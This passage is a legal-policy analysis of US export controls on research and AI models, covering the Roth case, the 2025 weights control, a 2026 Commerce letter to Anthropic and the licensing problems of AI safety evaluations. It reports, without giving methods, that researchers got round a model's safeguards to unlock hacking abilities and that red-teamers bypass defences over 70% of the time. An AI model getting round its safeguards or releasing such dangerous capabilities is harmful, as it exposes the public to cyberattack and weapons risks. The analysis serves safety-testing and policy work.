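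None of this became law. A year later, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) changed the definition of "export" and some related terms, and left the remaining definitions to separate rulemakings. The department moved the public domain rule from section 120.11 to section 120.34 when it reorganized the regulations in 2022. The rule still lists the eight channels and does not include the approval provision.

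The critics have the better reading of the text, because there would be no reason to mention approval in just one channel if every channel required it. The University of Nevada, Reno also treats the listed channels and explicit State Department authorization as alternatives. But if the department was right about what the ITAR already required, it never needed the 2015 amendment, so the amendment's failure doesn't prove that publishers are safe. Given the criminal penalties, most companies would ask for approval.

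### The Roth case

The best-known prosecution of an American professor over research data shows how the test can fail. John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and was an expert on plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company that Roth partly owned, to develop plasma devices that could steer small military drones. He worked on the project as a consultant.

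As Judge Boyce Martin explained in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract for the second phase that acknowledged export controls. Both the contract and the subcontract incorporated rules barring foreign nationals from the project. Roth nevertheless proposed one American and one Chinese graduate assistant. The American was to handle the controlled data at the company while the Chinese student, Xin Dai, worked separately at the university, but Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to a test device built for the project.

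When Roth wanted the Iranian student to take over from Dai, a university administrator sent Roth to the export control officer. He told her that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming lecture trip to China.

Roth went in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop containing a related weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defense articles and services without a license. He received 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

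The project reports failed the first question because they contained new test data that wasn't public. Roth's point about the public domain applied only to the underlying science, on which he and the company's Daniel Sherman, a former student, had co-authored a paper. The work didn't qualify as fundamental research either, even though Roth taught at an American university. It failed the fourth question because the government had paid for it under a contract that restricted who could see the data and work on it. The result would have been the same under the EAR, since BIS lists a ban on foreign participants as an example of a specific national security control.

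On appeal, Roth argued instead that the data wasn't military yet because the company planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The court rejected this, reasoning that the controls applied at every stage of the research because the final goal was to put the devices on military drones. The test device was also a controlled item, and publishing the research would not have changed that.

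The court also held that prosecutors did not have to prove Roth knew the items were on the Munitions List, only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The trial judge had told the jury that Roth had not acted willfully if he believed in good faith that his actions were legal. Roth could not easily claim he believed this, because the university's export control officer had told him by email and by phone that the data was controlled.

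## How have US controls on AI models treated published weights?

The US government has restricted exports of AI models twice. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of the largest models to the Commerce Control List, but exempted published weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most capable models by sending the company a letter. Neither restriction is still in force, but the government could try either approach again. Both raise the question of what an exemption for published information should cover when the information is a working AI system.

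### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned the chips used to train AI models. It also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, which covered the "parameters" (weights) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

An operation is a single arithmetic step. BIS showed how to count operations using a very simple model. For each piece of training data, running the model takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. Training therefore takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of data. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.

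Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted toward the total number of training operations, but collecting and sorting the data did not. BIS also covered models trained on other models' output. If more than 10% of the operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Otherwise, a company could have trained a small model on the output of a huge secret one and exported the small model freely.

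BIS used training computation to decide which models to control because computation is a reasonable proxy for performance, though the agency promised to consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already available from foreign developers and stored worldwide, so controlling them would have achieved little.

The license requirement applied to every country. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met certain security conditions. It let them hold the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For most other destinations, BIS would refuse a license by default. The rule also covered models that foreign companies had trained abroad using advanced chips subject to US controls.

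The controls had two important limits. Companies based in the United States or a partner country did not need a license to let their own foreign employees see the weights. BIS also put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A user in Brazil could keep using a controlled model, even though sending the weights to a Brazilian company would have required a license that BIS would probably have refused.

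BIS treated weights more strictly because they are easy to copy and because anyone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards. It warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do.

### The exclusions for open models

Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 excluded all published weights, as defined in section 734.7. Note 2 excluded the weights of closed models no more advanced than the best open one, because people have little reason to steal weights when they can download a model at least as good.

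To apply Note 2, officials had to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best published model with the most efficient published training methods. The control did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than that estimate. A developer could rely on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to classify its model.

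As open models improved, Note 2 would therefore have released more closed models from control. Note 1's definition of "published" has no nationality requirement, so a Chinese company could have caused this by posting a strong enough model online. BIS would have kept formal authority over American weights, but the practical threshold would have depended partly on decisions made in China.

The rules were more complicated for a company that trained an open model further and kept the new weights secret. Law firms reported different limits for the additional training, probably because BIS used two figures. In its introduction to the rule, BIS gave a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The text of the control, which has legal force, set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number estimated under Note 2, whichever was higher.

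Suppose a company downloaded an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and officials estimated under Note 2 that matching the best open model would take 8 × 10²⁵. A quarter of that estimate is 2 × 10²⁵, so the higher limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would have applied.

- If the company added 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 1.12 × 10²⁶, above the general threshold. But the additional training was within the limit, so the company could export the new weights without a license under 4E091. Under the figure in the introduction, it would have needed one.
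- If the company added 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would exceed the limit and the control would apply. The company could still escape the control by publishing the new weights.

If open models later improved enough to raise the Note 2 estimate to 4 × 10²⁶, the limit would rise to 10²⁶, and the control would cover neither version.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

BIS gave a legal reason and a policy reason for not controlling published weights. The legal reason was that published technology is not subject to the EAR, although BIS could have tried to add an exception to that rule for weights, as it had for encryption software and gun files.

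The policy reason was that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now." BIS did not know of any open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also said that small research groups need open weights to study safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks, and that small companies need them to build products such as translation tools. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's risks without the developer's permission.

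These benefits would remain as open models became more powerful, but the facts that kept the risks low would no longer hold. BIS recognized this and said the government would keep watching for new risks from open weights. It had deferred a decision about powerful open models, and the control ended before BIS had to make one.

### Repeal without a replacement

Exporters did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025. That month, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

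ECCN 4E091 stayed on the control list for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed it on November 19, 2026. The same rule kept and extended several controls on chips. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described only the part of the rule about remote access to computing power. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

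No entry on the Commerce Control List now names model weights, but unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR. BIS can therefore restrict their export based on who will receive them or how the recipient will use them. It can also impose a requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic while 4E091 was still formally on the list.

### The letter to Anthropic

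Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer describes it as essentially the company's Mythos model with safeguards that made it suitable for public use. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for government review of powerful models for up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order created no mandatory licensing. Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model.

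On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required a license before any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports cited by the firm traced the letter to an American company that had told senior officials researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The method reportedly gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

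HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check every user's nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for that model, but did not address Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved users were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

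The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access around the world. By then the company had changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship, presumably to comply with the letter.

The government kept negotiating with developers after the controls ended. In June it also persuaded OpenAI to release a new model to a small group of partners first. By October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had a broader framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could matter a great deal to a treaty body that wanted to test an American model itself.

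### Was access to the models an export?

Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

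The department had some factual basis for the military-intelligence ground, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software would interest a foreign intelligence service. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries and users, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world, including an Anthropic employee from Canada. Mayer Brown calls this use of the provision unprecedented.

It is also unclear what the department thought Anthropic was exporting. To count as technology, the models had to be necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and the letter did not identify one. BIS had treated weights as technology in 2025, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights.

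BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote. The AI Diffusion Rule had also left API access unrestricted. The department could argue that a chatbot that writes working attack code gives users more than ordinary online software does. That argument would support a claim that some of the model's answers are controlled, but it would not make every use of the model an export.

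The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in Congress in June, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. This is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers that an agency already has. But the government's new rule in November 2026 also suggests that BIS lacks the power. The rule requires a license to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. BIS regulated remote access mainly through the chips and did not need to treat each customer's access as an export.

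### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to vacate the order. It called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

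No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government would have had good reason to ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Legion could have replied that the department might send another letter at any time. Even if a judge had reached the merits, Legion would have been at a disadvantage because, as Cremean (2026) argues in a law review article, courts tend to defer to the government on export controls.

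Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer thinks this may have worked better than litigation would have. The restriction lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take. But Anthropic was the company best placed to challenge the letter, and because it didn't, the legal theory behind the letter remains untested.

### What such a letter means for researchers

The letter harmed research most by restricting access to the models. For two weeks, Anthropic needed a license to let a foreign employee test Mythos 5, even to check whether the model's safeguards worked. Outside researchers of every nationality lost access because the company had to shut both models down.

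The letter restricted Anthropic's models, which are distinct from findings about them. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, so it cannot cover findings that are already published. The limits of the department's other ground are less certain because it comes directly from the statute, but the department did not claim in the letter to change the exemption for published information. A researcher who had tested Fable 5 on June 11 could probably have posted a paper about it on June 13 without a license.

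The position before publication is less comfortable. If the government was right that the model itself was controlled technology, the fundamental research exclusion would have covered a team's results but not the model. The team could have discussed its results with a foreign colleague but would have needed a license to let that colleague use the model. (Whether a transcript of the model's answers can itself be controlled is a question for the next section.)

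A laboratory could also lose the exclusion for its unpublished results if it accepts a restricted model on the condition that only people approved by the government may work with it. A partial release like the one on June 26 could therefore help researchers get a model while making it harder for them to discuss what they find.

Mayer Brown sees two ways to read the letter. On the broad reading, a license could be needed whenever a foreign customer gets answers from an AI model or a foreign employee helps run one. On the narrow reading, the department was concerned about the hacking abilities of these particular models. The narrow reading fits the facts better, given what prompted the letter and how quickly the controls ended. But a university lawyer deciding whether to let an international team test a similar model could not safely rely on that reading.

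The letter may also discourage people from looking for problems. If the press reports are right, a safety finding led to the shutdown, and it did not have to be published to do so. Developers may now be less willing to give outsiders access to their models or to write up failures their own staff discover. But the government did learn of a serious weakness and the company had to respond, which is what safety testing is for. A public standard for when a finding will lead to controls would keep that benefit and discourage fewer people from testing. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern, using an existing temporary category on the control list.

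### The open-weight gap

Under the text of the regulations, Anthropic could have escaped the June letter by posting the weights of Fable 5 on the internet. Once published, the weights would no longer have been subject to the EAR, so the letter would have had nothing left to control. This result is absurd, because Anthropic needed a license to let one Canadian employee use the model but might have needed none to release it irreversibly to everyone in the world.

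Anthropic had no commercial reason to do this, and the government would surely have tried to stop it. But the AI Diffusion Rule had the same gap. A company that wanted to send its weights to one carefully chosen laboratory in India would have faced a presumption of denial. If it had published them instead, the laboratory and every foreign military could have downloaded them the same day. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that excluding published weights left the control covering only a narrow class of models.

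BIS's reasoning is the best argument for closing the gap for published weights. It presumed it would deny most license applications because a single diversion of powerful weights could be extremely dangerous and hard to reverse. Publishing weights deliberately has the same effect. It is also odd to treat weights as too dangerous for a secure foreign data center but acceptable once anyone can download them. BIS could avoid this contradiction only because open models were weaker than closed ones.

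Few companies would publish their weights just to avoid applying for a license, because weights are often a developer's most valuable property. The gap for published weights is therefore less serious as a means of evasion, and it mostly benefits developers who already wanted to release their models openly. Whether to close it depends mainly on whether the government should restrict open models at all.

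In the summer of 2026 that debate turned to China, whose companies were releasing strong open-weight models. Some administration officials suggested that export controls and other restrictions on those models were coming, in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the industry's campaign against such restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table," while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to an article in Lawfare.

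Some of the opposition to open weights was economic. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in more advanced models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that free models are little threat to the leading companies if customers still value the best models enough to pay for them. If customers prefer the free models, that is ordinary competition. In any case, protecting developers' revenue is a weak reason to restrict publication under a law meant for national security.

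US export controls are also badly suited to stopping Chinese open models, because Americans who download weights posted by a Chinese company are importing them. The United States can make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, or restrict American businesses that host the current one, but it cannot recall the files. A control on publishing weights would mainly restrict American developers. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models, since most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build advanced models themselves.

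The June episode gives this argument some support. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after Anthropic received its letter, according to another Lawfare article. The timing shows that foreign customers who lose an American model can quickly find another, though it doesn't prove that Z.ai was responding to the letter or that GLM-5.2 was as good as Fable 5.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, lists night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the cases where strict American controls encouraged buyers to go elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But he thinks unrestricted exports would inevitably reach China and Russia, and he doubts that technical safeguards can fix this permanently. He concludes that innovating faster would serve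 the United States better than relying on holding its rivals back.

A license requirement for open weights would also be hard to apply without ending openness altogether, because developers would have to check who their users are, and the model would then no longer be open to everyone. Another Just Security article makes this objection and adds that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States. A license requirement may also raise a constitutional problem, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

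Governments can still act on dangerous open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one plausible chokepoint. BIS reasoned in 2025 that nobody could train a model above its threshold without thousands of them, and unlike weights, chips are physical objects that cannot be copied. BIS followed the same logic in its November 2026 rule, which extended its chip controls and removed its control on weights.

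Regulators could also act before a model is released. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety testing for any model, whether Chinese or American. Tech Policy Press similarly opposes both banning open models and exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. Testing before release addresses the open-weight gap better than an export license does, because it can identify a dangerous model before anyone downloads it and it addresses misuse at home as well as abroad. It would still miss models from countries that refuse to test, which is one reason some people want an international agreement.

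If BIS restricts the publication of weights, the effect on research will depend heavily on how it words the exception. The EAR's term "technology" can cover both a file of weights and a written explanation of how to train a model, so an exception for "technology for developing advanced AI" could apply to research papers and safety reports. ECCN 4E091 was much narrower, covering only the values that a model learns during training. A new rule with that definition could restrict the release of a model while leaving researchers free to publish what they had learned about it.

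## When does an AI safety evaluation produce controlled information?

Developers ask their models for help making weapons to test whether the models can provide it. A good answer is an important safety finding, but it may also contain information that export law controls. The lab could then need a license to show the answer to a foreign member of its own team, even in the United States. Tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and missile-related abilities can all produce controlled information.

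*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how the biological tests work. Evaluators give the model long tasks that resemble several stages of a weapons project, ask it short questions and hold extended conversations with it. They may also ask it to design harmless organisms, a safer way to test its inventiveness. They record its answers and how easily someone could bypass its safeguards.

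### Why public training data doesn't settle the matter

The EAR define technology, and the ITAR define technical data, by what the information is for, not by who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a US legal policy group, makes this point in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. A detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous, and subject to the same controls, whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot.

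Models learn mostly from public text, which export law leaves alone, so their answers often contain nothing controlled. A model that repeats a textbook's account of how a toxin affects cells, for example, has released nothing new. But a model can also combine facts from many places into guidance that nobody has published. Suppose three public papers each describe part of a process, and a model puts the parts in order, fills in a missing step and corrects an error. The complete procedure may not be public even though the papers are.

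The ITAR don't list websites among the ways information enters the public domain, so a model could produce technical data just by repeating something it learned from a web page.

A model's answer doesn't count as published merely because anyone can use the model, since each answer goes to only one user. Offering a chatbot that would reveal a controlled procedure to someone who asked the right question therefore doesn't publish the procedure.

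Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says only that the EAR's definition of technology "arguably" covers a model's answers. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the case for controlling a particular answer is simpler than the case for controlling access to the model, because the user plainly receives the answer.

According to the same essay, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. On that view, a lab can give a foreign tester an account on the model without exporting anything. An export may happen later, when the model gives an answer containing controlled information, and the lab can't know in advance which answer will contain it.

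### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The institute tested whether publicly available models would produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. The team asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List, then assessed whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model produced likely technical data in at least one category.

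The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get around any safeguards. Safety evaluators usually try much harder. The institute cites research in which professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) bypassed models' defenses more than 70% of the time. A serious evaluation should therefore be more likely than these tests to produce controlled information.

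The institute presents the result as a proof of concept and doesn't report how often the models gave such answers. Nobody built the items to see if the answers were correct. This may also matter legally, because it is hard to argue that the information in a design that doesn't work is required to produce anything. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving people a roadmap, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

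These limits seriously weaken the tests as evidence of danger. They matter less for the legal question, because a single unauthorized release can be a violation. But the tests covered military items under the ITAR, so they provide little evidence of how often models produce controlled dual-use information under the EAR.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a lab in San Francisco wants to know whether its new model could help someone produce a toxin. Its safety team includes a British biologist on a work visa. The lab also hires an American testing company, which brings in a toxicologist from South Africa to work at its US office. Neither scientist has a green card.

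The EAR treat the two scientists differently because Britain belongs to the Australia Group and South Africa does not. The group's 43 members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and certain biological technologies can go to members without a license. Britain's membership makes no difference under the ITAR. The ITAR have some exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

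| Information | American colleague | British biologist | South African toxicologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR technology for a listed pathogen or toxin | No license | Usually no license | License usually needed |
| ITAR technical data on an agent modified for military use | No authorization | Authorization needed | Authorization needed |

The British biologist's advantage applies only to biology and chemistry. For missile technology on the Commerce Control List, BIS requires a license for nearly every country except Canada.

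The testing company begins by writing prompts. Most are questions that contain no technical information, so they are not controlled. But to test whether the model can finish a procedure, the testers may have to include most of the procedure in the prompt, and they also need an answer key. If this material comes from textbooks, the company can share it with anyone. If its experts wrote the material from their own unpublished knowledge, the company may need an EAR license to show it to the toxicologist, or State Department authorization to show either scientist anything about a militarized agent. The fundamental research exclusion could cover prompts that the company develops as part of its research and plans to publish. But testers often keep their best questions secret, partly so that future models don't learn the answers in training.

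The toxicologist then gets the model to explain an unpublished production step. If the step is controlled technology, this is probably an export to South Africa, even though no human at the lab has read the answer. The institute argues that the developer is most plausibly the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. The developer wouldn't automatically be excused from civil liability because someone got past the safeguards, and in an evaluation it is paying people to find ways to do that.

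The British biologist could probably have received the same answer without a license. If the model had explained how to adapt the toxin for military use, the ITAR might have applied and the lab would have needed authorization for both scientists. The exclusion would apply in either case only if the research met all its conditions, including an intention to publish the answer, and a safety team that has just found a dangerous procedure will rarely want to publish it.

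A report that describes only in general terms how the team ran the test is, like a summary score, very unlikely to contain controlled technology. But if the testing company attaches the transcripts, it must handle the whole report as its most sensitive page requires. Putting the transcripts in a separate file would be better, because the lab could then share the main report with the whole team and restrict the file to people who don't need a license or are covered by one.

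Finally, the lab's engineers have to fix the problem, and they may need to see the dangerous answers to write a filter that blocks them or to check that it works. Showing those answers to a foreign engineer raises the same licensing question as before. Explaining the filter's design is different because it needn't reveal the answers themselves. If the team plans to publish its filtering method, the exclusion could protect discussions of it while the work continues.

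Evaluations of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapons design from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The Energy Department has long maintained that this includes designs that private citizens work out themselves. On that view, a tester who got a new and workable design from a model might not be allowed to show it even to an American colleague who lacked a clearance.

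### Confidential results and published summaries

Bloomfield and colleagues explain that information a company keeps to itself generally doesn't qualify as published or as fundamental research. The company does not intend to publish its evaluation transcripts, and it has often made outside testers promise not to disclose them. The same rules apply to safety tests as to commercial projects, because the EAR have no special category for research meant to prevent harm.

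A published summary is much easier, because the EAR stop applying to it once the lab posts it online. Before then, the fundamental research exclusion can cover it if the work meets the usual conditions. (Whether removing dangerous details from the summary counts as a restriction on publishing is the subject of the next section.)

Anyone can share the institute's article about its tests of the four developers' models, including with a foreign government. But if the expert's judgment was right, the models' answers in those tests were technical data, and the institute would need authorization to show them to a foreign colleague.

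Companies can't use the ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research. They can still publish a summary of a test on military items, mainly because a good summary contains no technical data.

The exclusion therefore protects findings that a lab is willing to publish, but gives little protection to a lab that needs to share a dangerous result with only five foreign experts.

### Delays and staffing

Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish evaluations within weeks. A single evaluation may need several authorizations from two agencies, each with its own criteria. A lab can keep foreign specialists away from the sensitive parts of the test, risk a violation, or wait while its competitors release their models.

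Excluding foreigners would be a serious loss. Researchers at institutions in the United States, Britain and Switzerland published a paper in *Science* that exposed ways for AI to get around the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them. The problem also affects ordinary staff, since up to 70% of technical employees at the leading labs were born abroad, according to Lawfare. That figure overstates the number who would need a license, because many of those employees are now citizens or permanent residents.

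The delay is easier to manage if a lab plans ahead. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A lab with a stable team could apply once and use the same authorization for several models, provided it described the information broadly enough. This would help less if a test turned up something unexpected and the lab needed a new specialist immediately.

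Labs can also reduce the risk with what exporters call a technology control plan. An AI developer's plan would include logging how employees use internal models, screening the people who have access, training them in export law and auditing the results. The institute says that universities and defense companies already use such plans successfully. They are especially useful for models that a developer hasn't released, which may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards.

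### Could testing count as helping to make a weapon?

The EAR also restrict the activities of US persons, including permanent residents and US companies, wherever they are. Without authorization, they may not provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that an American tester who gets a model to describe steps toward a weapon could fear breaking this rule.

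They argue that the rule should be read to allow testing, because evaluating a model is different from developing a weapon. This seems right, since the tester is trying to prevent weapons and ordinarily has no reason to know that anyone will use the results to build one. But BIS hasn't said so explicitly, and a company lawyer may hesitate when the possible penalties include prison. The fundamental research exclusion may not settle the question either, since it exempts technology and software, while this rule restricts a person's conduct.

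BIS also has "catch-all" controls on items that aren't on its list. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, officials created them in the early 1990s for widely available items that could be useful for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These controls shouldn't affect a lab that shares results with vetted safety researchers unless it learns that one of its testers is working for a foreign weapons program.

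### Requests for an exemption

OpenAI raised the problem with the White House in October 2025. In a letter to Michael Kratsios mostly about electricity and infrastructure, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked for action on "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing." He wanted BIS and the State Department either to issue general authorizations for AI safety work or to confirm that companies didn't need them. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains." Granting it would have let companies work with vetted people without applying for individual licenses.

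Neither agency appears to have answered this request publicly. The Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic in June 2026 went in the opposite direction by requiring a license for the company's own foreign employees to use its best models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's November rule on chips, does mention the danger that advanced AI could help an adversary develop more effective weapons of mass destruction, and it restricts access to computing power in response.

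Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the agencies start by publishing guidance confirming that genuine biological safety evaluations serve national security and don't breach the rule on assisting weapons work. The guidance would also set deadlines for officials to answer applications related to evaluations, and explain how to get longer-term licenses.

The second step would be a safe harbor, a rule that protects people who meet its conditions. An EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption would let approved organizations test models with foreign specialists without applying each time. The agencies might limit the safe harbor to people from low-risk countries and require organizations to screen their staff, keep records of their evaluations and submit to audits. Under the proposal, the agencies would also address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since labs usually run them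 at the same time as the biological ones.

Their proposal has more safeguards than OpenAI's brief request, which doesn't specify who would vet the testers. But the South African toxicologist in the earlier example might still need a license, because a safe harbor for low-risk countries would mostly help people who already get generous treatment under the EAR. It would help allied scientists mainly under the ITAR.

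Most of the public evidence that export controls hinder safety evaluations comes from people who want the rules changed. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, and OpenAI has an interest in faster approvals. None of them cites an evaluation that the controls delayed or stopped. Their reading of the rules is persuasive, but it's difficult to say how much testing the rules have prevented.

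### Liability as a reason to test

Export controls also give developers a reason to test whether their models produce controlled information before customers find it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that if a public model gives a foreign user controlled biological information, the developer may be liable for the export. Since civil penalties don't require proof of intent, a developer that never tested its model couldn't defend itself simply by saying it didn't know the model could produce that information.

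Testing also creates evidence, which weakens the incentive to test. If a developer discovers that its model gives out controlled information and releases the model anyway, prosecutors can more easily show that the violation was willful. A developer that didn't test for this may face only a civil penalty. Some companies might therefore prefer to test less thoroughly or avoid writing down what they find.

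The agencies could correct this by protecting evaluations while leaving developers liable for what their released models do. Developers would then gain legal protection by testing and would still have a reason to fix what they found. But punishing every mistake would be unrealistic. The institute points out that an expert can need several hours to decide whether one answer is controlled, and that a chatbot can't reliably confirm a user's nationality. It recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibility for other dual-use information.

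### How security researchers won an exemption

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to new controls related to "intrusion software". This is, roughly, software that evades or defeats a device's defenses to take or change data, or to make the device run an outsider's instructions. Governments were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive regimes.

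The members controlled the systems used to create, operate and deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused much of the trouble. If a researcher finds a flaw in a phone and shows the manufacturer exactly how an attacker could exploit it, that explanation may also count as technology for developing intrusion software.

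Researchers who find a security flaw in a phone usually report it privately to the manufacturer, which is often in another country, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn about it. An exemption for published information was little help, because publishing first would have put every user of the phone at risk. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when a model gives a dangerous answer that only a few people should see.

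BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Security companies said they shared information about attacks across borders every day and couldn't wait for a license during an emergency. Other countries had already adopted the controls, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. BIS didn't adopt its proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the controls.

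In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first term covers finding a flaw and reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. The second covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

BIS issued the rule containing these exclusions in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule also created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows many other transfers without a license application. The exception has tighter limits for embargoed countries and for some users in countries such as China and Russia. No one can use it if they know or have reason to know that the item will be used to attack a system without its owner's permission.

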